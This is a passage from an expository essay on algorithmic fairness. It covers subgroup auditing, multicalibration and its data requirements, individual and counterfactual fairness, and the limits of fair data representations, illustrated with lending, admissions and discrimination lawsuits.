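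Stewart addresses the possible objection that everyone in some of these groups has the same outcome by giving an example where each group includes both outcomes. It has six people, divided by sex, by three races and by sexual orientation, and again only perfect scores work for all three partitions. In another six-person population, imperfect scores can be calibrated for both race and sex. He concludes that fair scores might exist for one year's defendants in a county but not for the next year's.

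But this worry depends on very small numbers. If at least one combination, such as black women, includes both people who would repay and people who would not, the bank can score everyone at the base rate of their combination. Those scores are imperfect, but they are calibrated for every combination and therefore for every race and both sexes. Stewart's impossible cases exclude this solution because each combination of race and sex contains only one person. Among thousands of defendants, that would hardly ever happen with two or three characteristics. Scoring people by base rates alone is a poor way to treat them, but a bank with more information can often make finer distinctions within each combination and stay calibrated.

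### *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

American courts faced the problem of combinations of groups long before computer scientists did. In the 1970s five black women sued General Motors, arguing that its seniority system prolonged the effects of past discrimination. As Crenshaw (1989) recounts in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the company had not hired black women before 1964, and all the black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority in a recession.

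In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a federal district court in Missouri ruled that the women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit against the company. The judge feared opening a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

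The women appealed, and in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the seniority claims for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just ruled that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Civil Rights Act took effect.

Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality", argued that the district court had let the experiences of white women define sex discrimination and those of black men define race discrimination, so black women were protected only as far as their experiences matched those of either group. She also pointed out that the court's objection should apply to white men who allege reverse discrimination. They can't show that the employer disadvantages white people or men in general, because white women and black men are unaffected. Yet she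 found no case in which a court had rejected white men's claims for combining race and sex. Other courts, including a federal appeals court in 1980, did accept that the law protects black women.

Stewart's theorem gives the judge's fear some mathematical support, since no useful system can be fair to every conceivable class. But race and sex, with two categories each, produce only four combinations, and the employer's records can show how it treated each of them. The theorem is no reason to consider only two broad groups when four are manageable.

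### Auditing a large family of groups

Kearns and colleagues propose testing a large but limited family of groups, such as every combination of the protected characteristics, or every group that can be picked out by a simple weighted formula based on those characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 full combinations, and twenty produce more than a million, so an auditor can't always check them one by one.

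An auditor can instead use a learning algorithm to search for the worst-treated group. To check approval rates, the auditor trains a model to predict the bank's decisions from the applicants' protected characteristics alone. If approvals and refusals are about equally common and the model predicts them better than chance, the people it marks as "approved" or "refused" form a group with an unusual approval rate.

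Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always solve this problem, even for simple combinations of characteristics. Ordinary machine-learning methods often work well in practice, but an audit that uses them may still miss bias.

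To build a system that passes the audit, they set up a game between two programs:

1. The learner chooses a classifier with as few errors as possible.
2. The auditor looks for the group with the largest violation.
3. If the violation exceeds the tolerance, the learner's objective gains a penalty for it.
4. The learner chooses again, taking the accumulated penalties into account, and the process repeats until neither side can improve much.

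The final system chooses at random among the classifiers from the different rounds. A solution always exists, because a constant classifier passes every such test.

The trial used records of 1,994 American communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Eighteen features, mostly concerning race, defined the groups, and the fairness criterion was equal false positive rates. Always predicting "low crime" was wrong about 30% of the time. The learner reduced this error to about 12% when the tolerance was loose, and to about 21% when the auditor could find no violation. Subgroup fairness therefore removed roughly half of the improvement over always predicting "low crime". These figures come from the training data and concern communities, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on new loan applicants.

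Systems designed to be fair on single characteristics often fail audits that check combinations of them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports experiments in which several common methods frequently met their targets for separate characteristics but substantially violated them for combinations.

The audit also has a serious gap, because it can pass a system that discriminates against a small group. It multiplies a group's share of the population by the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate, and compares the result with the tolerance. In the hiring example, black women are 5% of applicants, and the employer hires none of them but 49.5% of applicants overall. The product is 0.05 × 0.495, or just under 0.025, so with a tolerance of 0.025 the employer passes for every combination of race and sex. Kearns and colleagues discount small groups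 because estimates for them are unreliable. That is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't help the people in those groups.

### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to scores. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated for every group in a chosen family of groups, which may overlap. The family can include any group that a certain class of computations can identify from the recorded features.

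The basic algorithm repeatedly looks for a mistake and corrects it:

1. Give everyone the same starting score, such as 0.5.
2. Sort the current scores into narrow bands, such as 0.60 to 0.65.
3. For each group and each band, compare the average score with the share of people who actually have the property.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that group and band.
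5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose the algorithm starts from the scores in the example of 700 applicants, with the four combinations of race and sex as its groups. It finds that all the black women and all the white men who score 2/3 repay, so it raises their scores to 1. It lowers the scores of black men and white women to 1/2. The scores are now calibrated for all four groups. The bank's cut-off is 0.75, so it previously lent to nobody. It now lends to 100 black women and 100 white men, all of whom repay.

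Because groups overlap, correcting one group's scores can make another group's average wrong. The algorithm can't repeat the same corrections forever, though, because each one makes the scores more accurate. If the average score of n people is wrong by d, adding the difference to each score reduces the sum of their squared errors by exactly nd². For the black women this is 100 × (1/3)², or about 11. The four corrections together reduce the total from 133 to 100.

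The same calculation limits the number of corrections. Suppose the algorithm ignores gaps below 0.05 and any part of a group that contains less than 1% of the population. Each correction then lowers the average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, leaving aside errors from having too little data. A starting score of 0.5 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.25, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. But a large family of groups makes step 3 difficult, because finding a miscalibrated group is the same kind of learning problem that Kearns and colleagues' auditor has to solve.

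Multicalibration requires less sacrifice than equal error rates, because the corrections improve accuracy. But groups with different base rates will generally still have different error rates. And if group membership can't be inferred from the other features, the bank has to use it to make the corrections, so the system can't be group-blind.

The method also depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), distinguishes bias already in the training data from bias that the analysis adds, and addresses the second. Multicalibration therefore can't correct for arrest records that exaggerate one group's crime, as in Castro's example.

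### How much data it takes

Researchers have recently worked out how much data multicalibration requires. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), a group's error is the average gap between scores and outcomes, weighted by the group's share of the population. The table shows how the required number of past cases grows as ε, the largest error permitted in any group, shrinks. It leaves out slower-growing factors.

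| Guarantee | Cases needed grow like | Halving ε multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration for the population as a whole | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 |
| Multicalibration, methods from 2022 | 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
| Multicalibration, using a 2025 method | 1/ε³ | 8 |

The 2026 paper proved that the rate in the last row is the best possible when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. A 2025 result had ruled out anything better than 1/ε^2.5, but only for systems that do not assign scores at random. The methods that reach the best rate use randomness, so two applicants with identical records could get different scores by chance.

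Adding groups requires little extra data, since the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For a short, fixed list of groups, the rate returns to 1/ε², because k groups divide people into at most 2^k cells and the bank can estimate the base rate in each cell separately. Two groups give at most four cells, but ten could give 1,024, so the better rate may be of little practical use.

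Some lenders will want to predict more than one number, such as the average loss on a loan and how much losses vary. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that the amount of data needed rises to about 1/ε^(k+2) for k such linked quantities, when k is at least 2. Halving the error for an average and a variance together would take about 16 times as much data.

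All these guarantees, like the audit, weight a group's error by its share of the population, so they allow larger errors for smaller groups. In the example of 700 applicants, black women are one seventh of the population and their scores are too low by one third, which counts as an error of 1/21, or about 0.048. The original scores, which led the bank to refuse every black woman, would therefore already satisfy a tolerance of 0.05. A regulator who cares about each group equally would have to measure the error within each group, which would require far more data on the smallest groups.

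### Small groups and weak evidence

Chance distorts the figures most for small groups. If 80% of a group would repay, the observed rate typically differs from 80% by about 4 percentage points in a sample of 100, but by about 20 in a sample of 4. An auditor who finds no significant disparity in a group of four has learned almost nothing about how the bank treats such people.

Testing more groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about 50 will appear to face bias even if the system treats everyone alike. A stricter standard of proof avoids most of these false alarms but makes real bias in small groups harder to detect. Dividing people more finely makes both problems worse. Ten characteristics that each split 1,000 applicants in half produce 1,024 combinations, with about one person in each on average.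 This is close to treating each person as a separate group, where calibration is impossible without perfect prediction.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case that Crenshaw discusses, a black woman claimed that the company discriminated by race and sex in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, black women held at most 2.2% of its first-level supervisory jobs, and white men held at least 70%. But the courts did not let Moore represent all women or all black employees, so she had to rely on statistics about black women alone. Promoting two more black women to supervisory jobs would have produced the number expected from their share of employees, and the appeals court was unwilling to infer a disparate impact from so small a shortfall.

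The court's point about the numbers was reasonable, since a shortfall of two can easily arise by chance. But its earlier decision had taken away the larger samples that might have supported her claim. An investigator can sometimes make up for a small sample by combining several years of records or looking at how the employer made individual decisions. Evidence about women in general and black employees in general can also help, provided nobody treats it as proof that black women fare no worse than either group.

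### Who chooses the family

Data can show that a bank's scores are too low for black women, but not whether the bank owes black women a separate test. Stewart borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who imagined size 8 shoes becoming almost impossible to find. People who wear that size might then come to see themselves as a group with a common grievance. Nothing in the shoe-size data would have singled them out beforehand, so Stewart doubts that anyone can draw up a final list of relevant groups.

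Hebert-Johnson and colleagues' approach reduces the need for a list, because their family can include every group that a reasonably simple computation can identify. But the computation can use only what the bank has recorded. If the bank has no data on disability, the family may contain no group that corresponds to disabled applicants. Someone also has to decide how simple the computations must be and how heavily to discount small groups.

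Such choices can have odd effects. Kearns and colleagues mention Facebook's rules on hate speech, which ProPublica investigated in 2017. The rules protected any group defined by a combination of listed characteristics, including race, sex and religion. Age was not on the list, so the rules protected white men but not black children.

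## Do individual and causal definitions escape the dilemma?

Any criterion that compares groups requires someone to decide which groups to compare. One way to avoid that decision is to compare people two at a time, whatever groups they belong to. Another is to ask what would have happened to the same person if their race or sex had been different.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. Their condition covers systems that make decisions partly by chance. For any two people x and y,

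D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities that x faces, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be the difference between their chances of approval. The function d, which Dwork and colleagues call a metric, specifies how different two people are for the task in question. If d is 0.1 for two applicants, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

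Suppose the bank in the lending example measures the distance between two applicants by the difference in their scores. Applicants who score 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.6 apart, so their chances of a loan may differ by at most 60 percentage points. The bank's present rule breaks this condition because it lends to everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody who scores 0.2. The most profitable rule that meets the condition gives each high scorer a 60% chance of a loan, which cuts the bank's average profit from 15 to 9. Sharp cut-offs also break the condition whenever scores are finely graded. With a cut-off of 0.75, applicants who score 0.74 and 0.76 get opposite decisions although they are only 0.02 apart.

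A constant rule satisfies the condition under any metric, and so does a lottery, because everyone faces the same probabilities and the left-hand side is always zero. Dwork and colleagues mention this to show that a solution always exists. They then look for the solution that best serves the decision-maker, which is often more useful than a lottery. But what the condition permits depends entirely on the metric:

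| Distance between two applicants | What the condition means for the bank |
|---|---|
| The difference between their scores | The chances of people who score 0.8 and 0.2 may differ by up to 60 points |
| The difference between their ranks within their own groups, with ties broken at random | Demographic parity, because the 30th-ranked applicants in A and B must have the same chance |
| 0 within a group and 1 between groups | The bank may lend to all of A and none of B |

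The last metric is absurd, but the formula doesn't exclude it. Westen raised the same objection to the principle of treating likes alike. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They want the metric to reflect who is truly similar, or society's best approximation of that, and they suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could set it publicly. They also allow "adjusted" metrics, like the extra points some colleges add to disadvantaged applicants' SAT scores.

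Group differences also enter through the metric. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees approximate demographic parity exactly when the two groups are close together under the metric. The distance between groups is the smallest average movement needed to make one group's distribution match the other's. In the lending example, a quarter of B would have to move from 0.2 to 0.8, so the distance is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Approval rates may therefore differ by up to 15 points. A lender that approves 60% of high scorers and no low scorers reaches this limit, with approval rates of 30% in A and 15% in B.

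### Finding a metric

Researchers still have no general way to obtain a metric. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) explains that observed data cannot determine one without further context. In its example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, specialists could at least judge how similar two images are in the relevant respects. Lending and parole have no specialists whose judgement everyone accepts.

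An alternative called maxmin fairness does not need a metric. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes it as considering people's chances before the decision and giving priority to whoever is worst off. If the bank could make 75 loans and nothing else restricted its choice, the result would again be a lottery.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked the public for help with a metric for predicting reoffending. Their 234 participants judged 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one high-risk and the other low-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

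Participants called the different ratings fair 54% of the time when they saw only criminal histories, and between 54% and 58% of the time when they saw one more feature. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers nonetheless concluded that a metric should include age and sex but not race. They relied partly on participants' written reasons. Participants used age to defend the different ratings in 62% of the 66 reasons that mentioned it, but did not use race this way in any of the 13 that mentioned race. The researchers also made legal arguments, for example that American courts examine distinctions by age less strictly than distinctions by race.

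In every condition, participants accepted opposite ratings for supposedly similar defendants in most judgements. By the study's own logic, such judgements count against the metric. Either the defendants were less similar than the researchers thought, or many people do not believe that defendants this similar must get the same rating.

### Ability, records and decisions

A metric can be applied only to recorded features, and the records may be misleading. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, therefore distinguish three "spaces":

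- The construct space contains the qualities that should determine the decision, such as an applicant's perseverance.
- The observed space contains what the institution can record, such as the applicant's answers to a survey about perseverance.
- The decision space contains the results, such as admission or rejection.

"On the (im)possibility of fairness" defines a process as fair if people who are close in the construct space (their real qualities) are also close in the decision space (the outcomes they receive). Nobody can observe the construct space, so a college must make an assumption about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the real distances between people, apart from small errors. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, even if their records differ.

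If the first assumption is true, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly will also treat people with similar abilities similarly. The errors in the records and in the rule can add up, but both are small. Friedler and colleagues call a process non-discriminatory if it does not distort differences between groups much more than differences within groups. If "we're all equal" is true, a rule that gives each group similar results meets this definition.

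This second guarantee protects groups and does little for individuals, since a separate lottery in each group would satisfy it.

Suppose applicants from group A average 600 on an admissions test and those from group B average 550, with the same spread. The college has one place left, for either an applicant from A who scored 590 or an applicant from B who scored 570. If the test is accurate, the applicant from A is ahead by 20 points. But if the groups are equally able and the test underestimates everyone in B by 50 points, the applicant from B should have scored 620 and is ahead by 30. The scores would be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

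Later results could provide some evidence. If students from B who scored 550 graduated as often as students from A who scored 600, the test probably underestimated B's students, which is the kind of bias Cleary looked for. But graduation is also only a record, and it may depend on money or biased grading, so the same question arises about it.

Data can't always settle whether to treat groups as equal, because "we're all equal" can also be a moral position. A college may accept that applicants from B are less well prepared but think it should not hold the effects of bad schools against them. Friedler and colleagues connect this choice to when in life a college thinks it should equalize opportunity. A college that wants to reward potential at birth will treat the same records differently from one that wants students who are ready now.

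Choosing the wrong assumption leads to unfair decisions. If "what you see is what you get" holds, equalising the groups' results treats similar people differently. If the records are biased against B, following them closely passes the bias on to the decisions. Both assumptions are true when equally able groups also have accurate records. If B is somewhat less prepared and the test exaggerates the gap, both are false and neither guarantee applies.

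### Asking what would have happened

Causal definitions start from an explanation of how the records came about. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount the standard example in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes but only 35% of the women. The gap vanished when men and women were compared within each department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

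Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, give an invented version with round numbers:

| | Women: applicants | Women admitted | Men: applicants | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 750 | 32% | 250 | 32% |
| Electrical engineering | 250 | 52% | 750 | 52% |
| Total | 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 | 47% |

The paper gives 46% for men, but its own counts work out to 47%. Zhang and colleagues count only the direct effect of sex on the decision as discrimination, and they find none here because choice of subject fully explains the gap between men and women.

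In another of their examples, a university admits men and women at equal rates overall and in each subject, but still discriminates. Among computer science applicants with low test scores, it admits 30% of women and 36% of men. Among those with high scores, it admits 50% of women and 40% of men. The gaps cancel out in the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that comparing men and women who match on all the other direct causes of the decision is enough to find every such case. This requires correctly identifying those causes.

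A broader definition also counts indirect effects. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate it with a diagram of college admissions, in which each arrow means "affects":

- race → educational opportunity
- educational opportunity → preparation for college
- educational opportunity and preparation → test score
- race and test score → admission decision
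- preparation and admission decision → graduation

The college sees only race and test score. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that an applicant's chance of admission stay the same if their race had been different:

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

D is 1 if the college admits the applicant and 0 if not, and D(a′) is what the decision would have been if the applicant's race had been a′. X is the applicant's recorded features, and E[… | X] is the average over everyone with those features. In this definition, changing someone's race also changes everything race affects, including their schooling and test score.

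*Path-specific fairness* applies the requirement to only some of the causal paths. A college might accept that race affects admission through preparation, because well-prepared students do better. But it might object to race affecting the test scores of equally prepared students through access to coaching.

Under the equations in Nilforoshan and colleagues' example, suppose an applicant from the disadvantaged racial group has average luck at every stage and a test score of 50. In the other group, the same applicant would have scored 59, because better opportunities would have improved both preparation and test-taking. If those opportunities had improved only test-taking and left preparation unchanged, the score would have been 54.

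*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that counterfactual fairness protects people whom group criteria neglect. A university could reach demographic parity by admitting only the women who faced the fewest barriers. Counterfactual fairness would not allow this, because each woman must have the same chance of admission she would have had as a man. The paper adds that counterfactual fairness corrects for past barriers only as far as the assumed causal diagram describes them.

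### What happens to the admitted class

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants from this diagram. A third belonged to the disadvantaged group, which had fewer opportunities on average, and the college could admit half of all applicants. For each of several causal definitions, they found the policy that best combined graduation and diversity. They valued admitting a student from the disadvantaged group as much as raising a student's chance of graduating by 25 percentage points.

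For every one of these policies, some other policy would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and also produced more graduates. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy allowed was to give every applicant a 50% chance of admission, regardless of test score. Path-specific fairness led to the same lottery when it forbade only the route from opportunity to test score.

The equations imply that roughly 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted by lottery would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top half of each group by test score, it would take as many students from the disadvantaged group, and roughly 38,000 students would graduate. It could then replace a few students from the other group with disadvantaged applicants, which would give it more disadvantaged students than the lottery and still far more graduates.

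Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that such losses are almost unavoidable under most of the causal definitions they studied. Suppose a college's decision-makers all care about graduation and diversity but disagree about how much diversity matters. They would all prefer some other policy to any that doesn't rank applicants within each of two groups by their chance of graduating and set a cut-off for each group. Once the college has chosen one cut-off, the number of places determines the other, so the college has only one number to adjust.

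The fairness definitions usually require several equations to hold. For example, counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups, both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. The college can choose its cut-off to satisfy one equation, but the other then holds only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicant pool would break it. This is what "almost always" means in the theorem, which also assumes that applicants' values to the college are spread smoothly, without bunching at a few points. The theorem does not give the size of the losses.

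The exception is counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. Even this definition leads to worse results on both counts in some common cases, including the simulated one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by many of the same researchers, reaches a similar conclusion about fairness definitions more generally.

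The theorem compares policies only on graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks a college wrongs applicants by letting race affect their chances, even indirectly, could prefer a policy that avoids this even if fewer students graduate. The policies that do better on those two measures may also use a different cut-off for each race, which many people consider discriminatory and which the US Supreme Court largely ruled out for college admissions in 2023. The theorem is a stronger objection to causal fairness for anyone who supports it in order to help the disadvantaged group.

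*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same example to argue that the only reasonable measure of unfairness is the effect of decisions on people's lives. It compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what the rate would be if the college did not exist. This comparison would show which group benefits more from the college, but not whether the college treated two particular applicants alike.

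### Why everyone gets the same chance

A short proof shows that counterfactual fairness can force a lottery. Suppose applicants in group A with a test score of 70 have the highest chance of admission, 90%. If they had belonged to group B, they would have had a range of test scores, and counterfactual fairness requires their average chance across those scores to be 90% also. No one has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every one of those scores in B also carries a 90% chance.

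If those applicants could have had any score in B, everyone in B must have a 90% chance. Every applicant in A would then have had a 90% chance as a member of B, so each must have a 90% chance in A as well. If the college has room for only half of the applicants, then by the same argument, everyone has at most a 50% chance.

This conclusion depends on several conditions:

- The definition must apply separately to every combination of recorded features.
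- Changing someone's race must be able to turn their record into any record found in the other group.
- Race must affect every recorded feature on which the college might otherwise base its decision.

The college may use any feature that race does not affect. In one of Nilforoshan and colleagues' variations, the college also records applicants' ages, which are unrelated to race. It could then admit people by age but still not by test score, which would be little improvement.

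The lottery also disappears if race changes every test score by exactly the same amount. If being in the disadvantaged group always lowered an applicant's score by 9 points, the college could set a cut-off of 51 for that group and 60 for the other. Each applicant would then get the same decision in either group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, because race affects people's education in many different ways.

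Even without a forced lottery, counterfactual fairness can bring back the conflict between group criteria. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of the Berkeley case with no hidden common causes. In such a model, the rate at which women would be admitted if they were men equals the men's actual rate. If men and women would graduate at different rates, a college that satisfies demographic parity can also satisfy equalized odds only by making admission unrelated to graduation.

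*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) examines a related pair of requirements: changing a person's group must affect neither their treatment nor their expected result. Suppose a clinic has two drugs, one of which works better for men by 6 points and the other better for women by 3. If everyone has the same chance of getting the first drug, the average results for men and women are equal only when that chance is one-third, because 6 × 1/3 equals 3 × 2/3. If both drugs worked better for men, no policy could satisfy both requirements. The paper proves that at most one policy can satisfy them.

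### Allowing some paths, or comparing fewer features

One reply is to forbid fewer of the effects of race. If the college objects only to the direct arrow from race to the decision, as Zhang and colleagues do, it can admit people by test score as long as it ignores race. This avoids the lottery, but in the admissions diagram it amounts to group-blindness. The test scores still reflect unequal schooling, and this definition doesn't count that as discrimination. Allowing only the effects that pass through preparation is morally more attractive. But it can still produce a lottery, as the simulation showed, because the college sees the test score and can't tell how much of it comes from preparation.

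Deciding which paths to allow requires a moral judgment that can't be read off the diagram. At Berkeley, choice of department is a good justification for the admissions gap if women freely preferred the departments they applied to, but a much worse one if professors in other departments discouraged them from applying. The admission figures could be the same in both cases.

Another reply is to condition on fewer features. The college could sort applicants into broad categories, rather than checking each combination of race and test score, and require only that the average chance of admission in each category stay the same if applicants' race were changed. The theorem that forces a lottery does not apply here. But Nilforoshan and colleagues' other theorem usually does, as long as the categories distinguish at least two kinds of applicant, so some other policy will almost always be better for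 both graduation and diversity. Averaging also protects individuals less, since one applicant's gain from a change of race can cancel another's loss.

### Can race be changed while the person stays the same?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagrams themselves. These causal models assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. An arrow from sex to choice of department therefore assumes that sex is separate from its connection with certain subjects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex or race are part of what makes these social categories what they are.

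Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. A diagram might show Sunday Mass and belief in papal infallibility as effects of being Catholic. We can easily imagine one Catholic who skips Mass. But suppose all Catholics gave up Mass and attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead. Modularity implies that "Catholic" would still mean the same thing and have all its other effects, which is hard to believe. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this kind of relation constitutive. Similarly, being August is part of what makes it summer in the Northern Hemisphere, rather than a cause of summer there.

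Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social category. If so, no one can isolate the effect of sex on admission by holding choice of department fixed, because the two are not separate. They would instead map the practices and beliefs that make up a category, and then debate which ways of acting on them are wrong. This could improve the debate, but it does not give a bank a test to apply to its formula.

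Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and mention a partial solution, which is to change only how the decision-maker perceives someone's race. The French hiring test did something similar by varying the applicants' names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake, since a name brings to mind many social associations, not an isolated trait. Their objection affects only how to describe what the recruiters responded to, since the recruiters still treated similar applications differently.

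The objection is much harder to answer for full counterfactual fairness, which depends on what an applicant's schooling, preparation and test score would have been if they had been another race. Researchers can't test this by experiment, and those who draw different causal diagrams may reach opposite conclusions about whether the same college is fair.

### Imagining a world without the injustice

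Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose changing society instead of the person in the thought experiment. They compare two systems for sending out police patrols. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to detect crimes in progress. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where past injustice has led to more crime.

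A test that switches race can't distinguish between the two systems. If a neighbourhood's racial make-up had been different, its history and crime rate would probably have been different too, and both systems would have sent fewer patrols. Yet the predictive system seems less fair. Loi and colleagues therefore ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. A camera would still show who committed a robbery, but without segregation and poverty, they argue, crime would be more evenly spread, so past crime records would be much less useful for predicting where the next crime would happen.

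A system that predicts thefts around busy railway stations and sends patrols there can pass the test, because thefts would probably cluster there even in a just society. Evidence that fails the test can still be used, but Loi and colleagues conclude that institutions should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their freedom.

The same test could be applied to features in a loan application. A postcode that predicts default only because of past segregation would fail. A record of missed payments might pass, since it would probably still predict default in a just society. But missed payments may be more common in B because of the same history, so a bank could pass the test and still refuse far more people in B than in A, just as the cameras still lead to more police being sent to minority neighbourhoods.

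## Can a general-purpose system be made non-discriminatory for every task?

The definitions of fairness discussed so far apply to one decision at a time, such as whether to approve a loan. But the same records can serve many purposes. A credit bureau's files, for example, may help a bank choose borrowers, a landlord choose tenants and an employer choose staff. It would be simpler to clean the data once, so that nobody could use them to discriminate in any later decision.

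### Cleaning the data once

In 2013 the computer scientist Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed doing this with what they called fair representations. A representation converts each person's record into a new one, and anyone making predictions gets only the new record. They hoped this would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier" (quoted in Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, *Impossibility results for fair representations*, 2021).

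For one known population, the idea works for demographic parity. In the lending example, 50 of the 100 applicants in A score 0.8, compared with 25 of the 100 in B. Suppose a data curator replaces the scores with labels. Everyone in B who scores 0.8 becomes "strong", as does a random half of the high scorers in A, and everyone else becomes "weak". A quarter of each group is now "strong". If the bank knows nothing else about the applicants and approves a share p of the strong and q of the weak, its approval rate in both groups is

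0.25p + 0.75q

Even a banker who wanted to keep out group B could not do so with these labels.

Lechner and colleagues call this kind of protection adversarial fairness because it covers every rule anyone could build from the cleaned data, including a malicious one. They also consider users who care only about accuracy and users who actively look for a fair rule.

### When the applicants change

The curator balanced the labels for those 200 applicants. Suppose a second branch also gets 100 applicants from each group, but 90 in A score 0.8, compared with 10 in B. The same procedure labels 45 people in A and 10 in B "strong". If the branch lends to everyone labeled "strong", it approves 45% of A and 10% of B.

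Lechner and colleagues proved that no other way of cleaning the data avoids this problem. Take any rule that approves some people and refuses others:

1. Suppose the rule approves someone in A and refuses someone in B. In a population made up only of people like these two, it approves 100% of A and 0% of B.
2. Otherwise, the rule either approves nobody in A or refuses nobody in B.
3. If it approves nobody in A, the people it approves must be in B. If it refuses nobody in B, the people it refuses must be in A.
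4. In both cases, the rule refuses someone in A and approves someone in B. A population made up only of people like them has approval rates of 0% and 100%.

Among rules that make no random choices, therefore, only a constant rule keeps demographic parity in every possible population. A pure lottery would also keep it. If cleaned data distinguish between people at all, somebody can use them to build a rule that isn't constant, so nobody can guarantee that every rule built from them will keep parity.

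Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They say the ratio that matters for fairness at the branch is 80 to 37, which the curator could not have known. But a change in group sizes does no harm by itself. A rule that approves a quarter of each group would make 20 loans in the first and about 9 in the second, which still satisfies demographic parity. The problem arises when the applicants from either group are not typical of that group, for instance because the branch is next to a large employer that hires mostly from one group.

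The proof also uses the worst possible population, which a real branch would rarely encounter. It shows that no guarantee can cover every population, but the gaps could still be small in most of them.

The guarantee does hold if the curator knows who the applicants will be. Lechner and colleagues say that most, if not all, earlier papers with positive results assumed this, often without stating it. They think the assumption is rarely realistic, because applicants differ between branches, loan sizes and years. A bank could check its own applicants every year and relabel them when necessary, but this would mean giving up on cleaning the data once for everyone.

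### Two tasks from the same data

Equalized odds creates a further difficulty, even if the population never changes. For a single task, a representation can satisfy it perfectly by containing only the right answer. If the bank knows only whether each applicant would repay, it can't treat creditworthy people in groups A and B differently.

A system that serves a second task must include an answer for that task, and someone can misuse that answer in the first task. Suppose the cleaned records also include, for employers, whether each person would stay in a job for five years. Among people who would repay a loan, 80% of those in A would stay, but only 40% of those in B. A bank could ignore the answers about repayment and lend only to people who would stay in a job. It would then approve 80% of the people in A who would repay, but only 40% of those in B.

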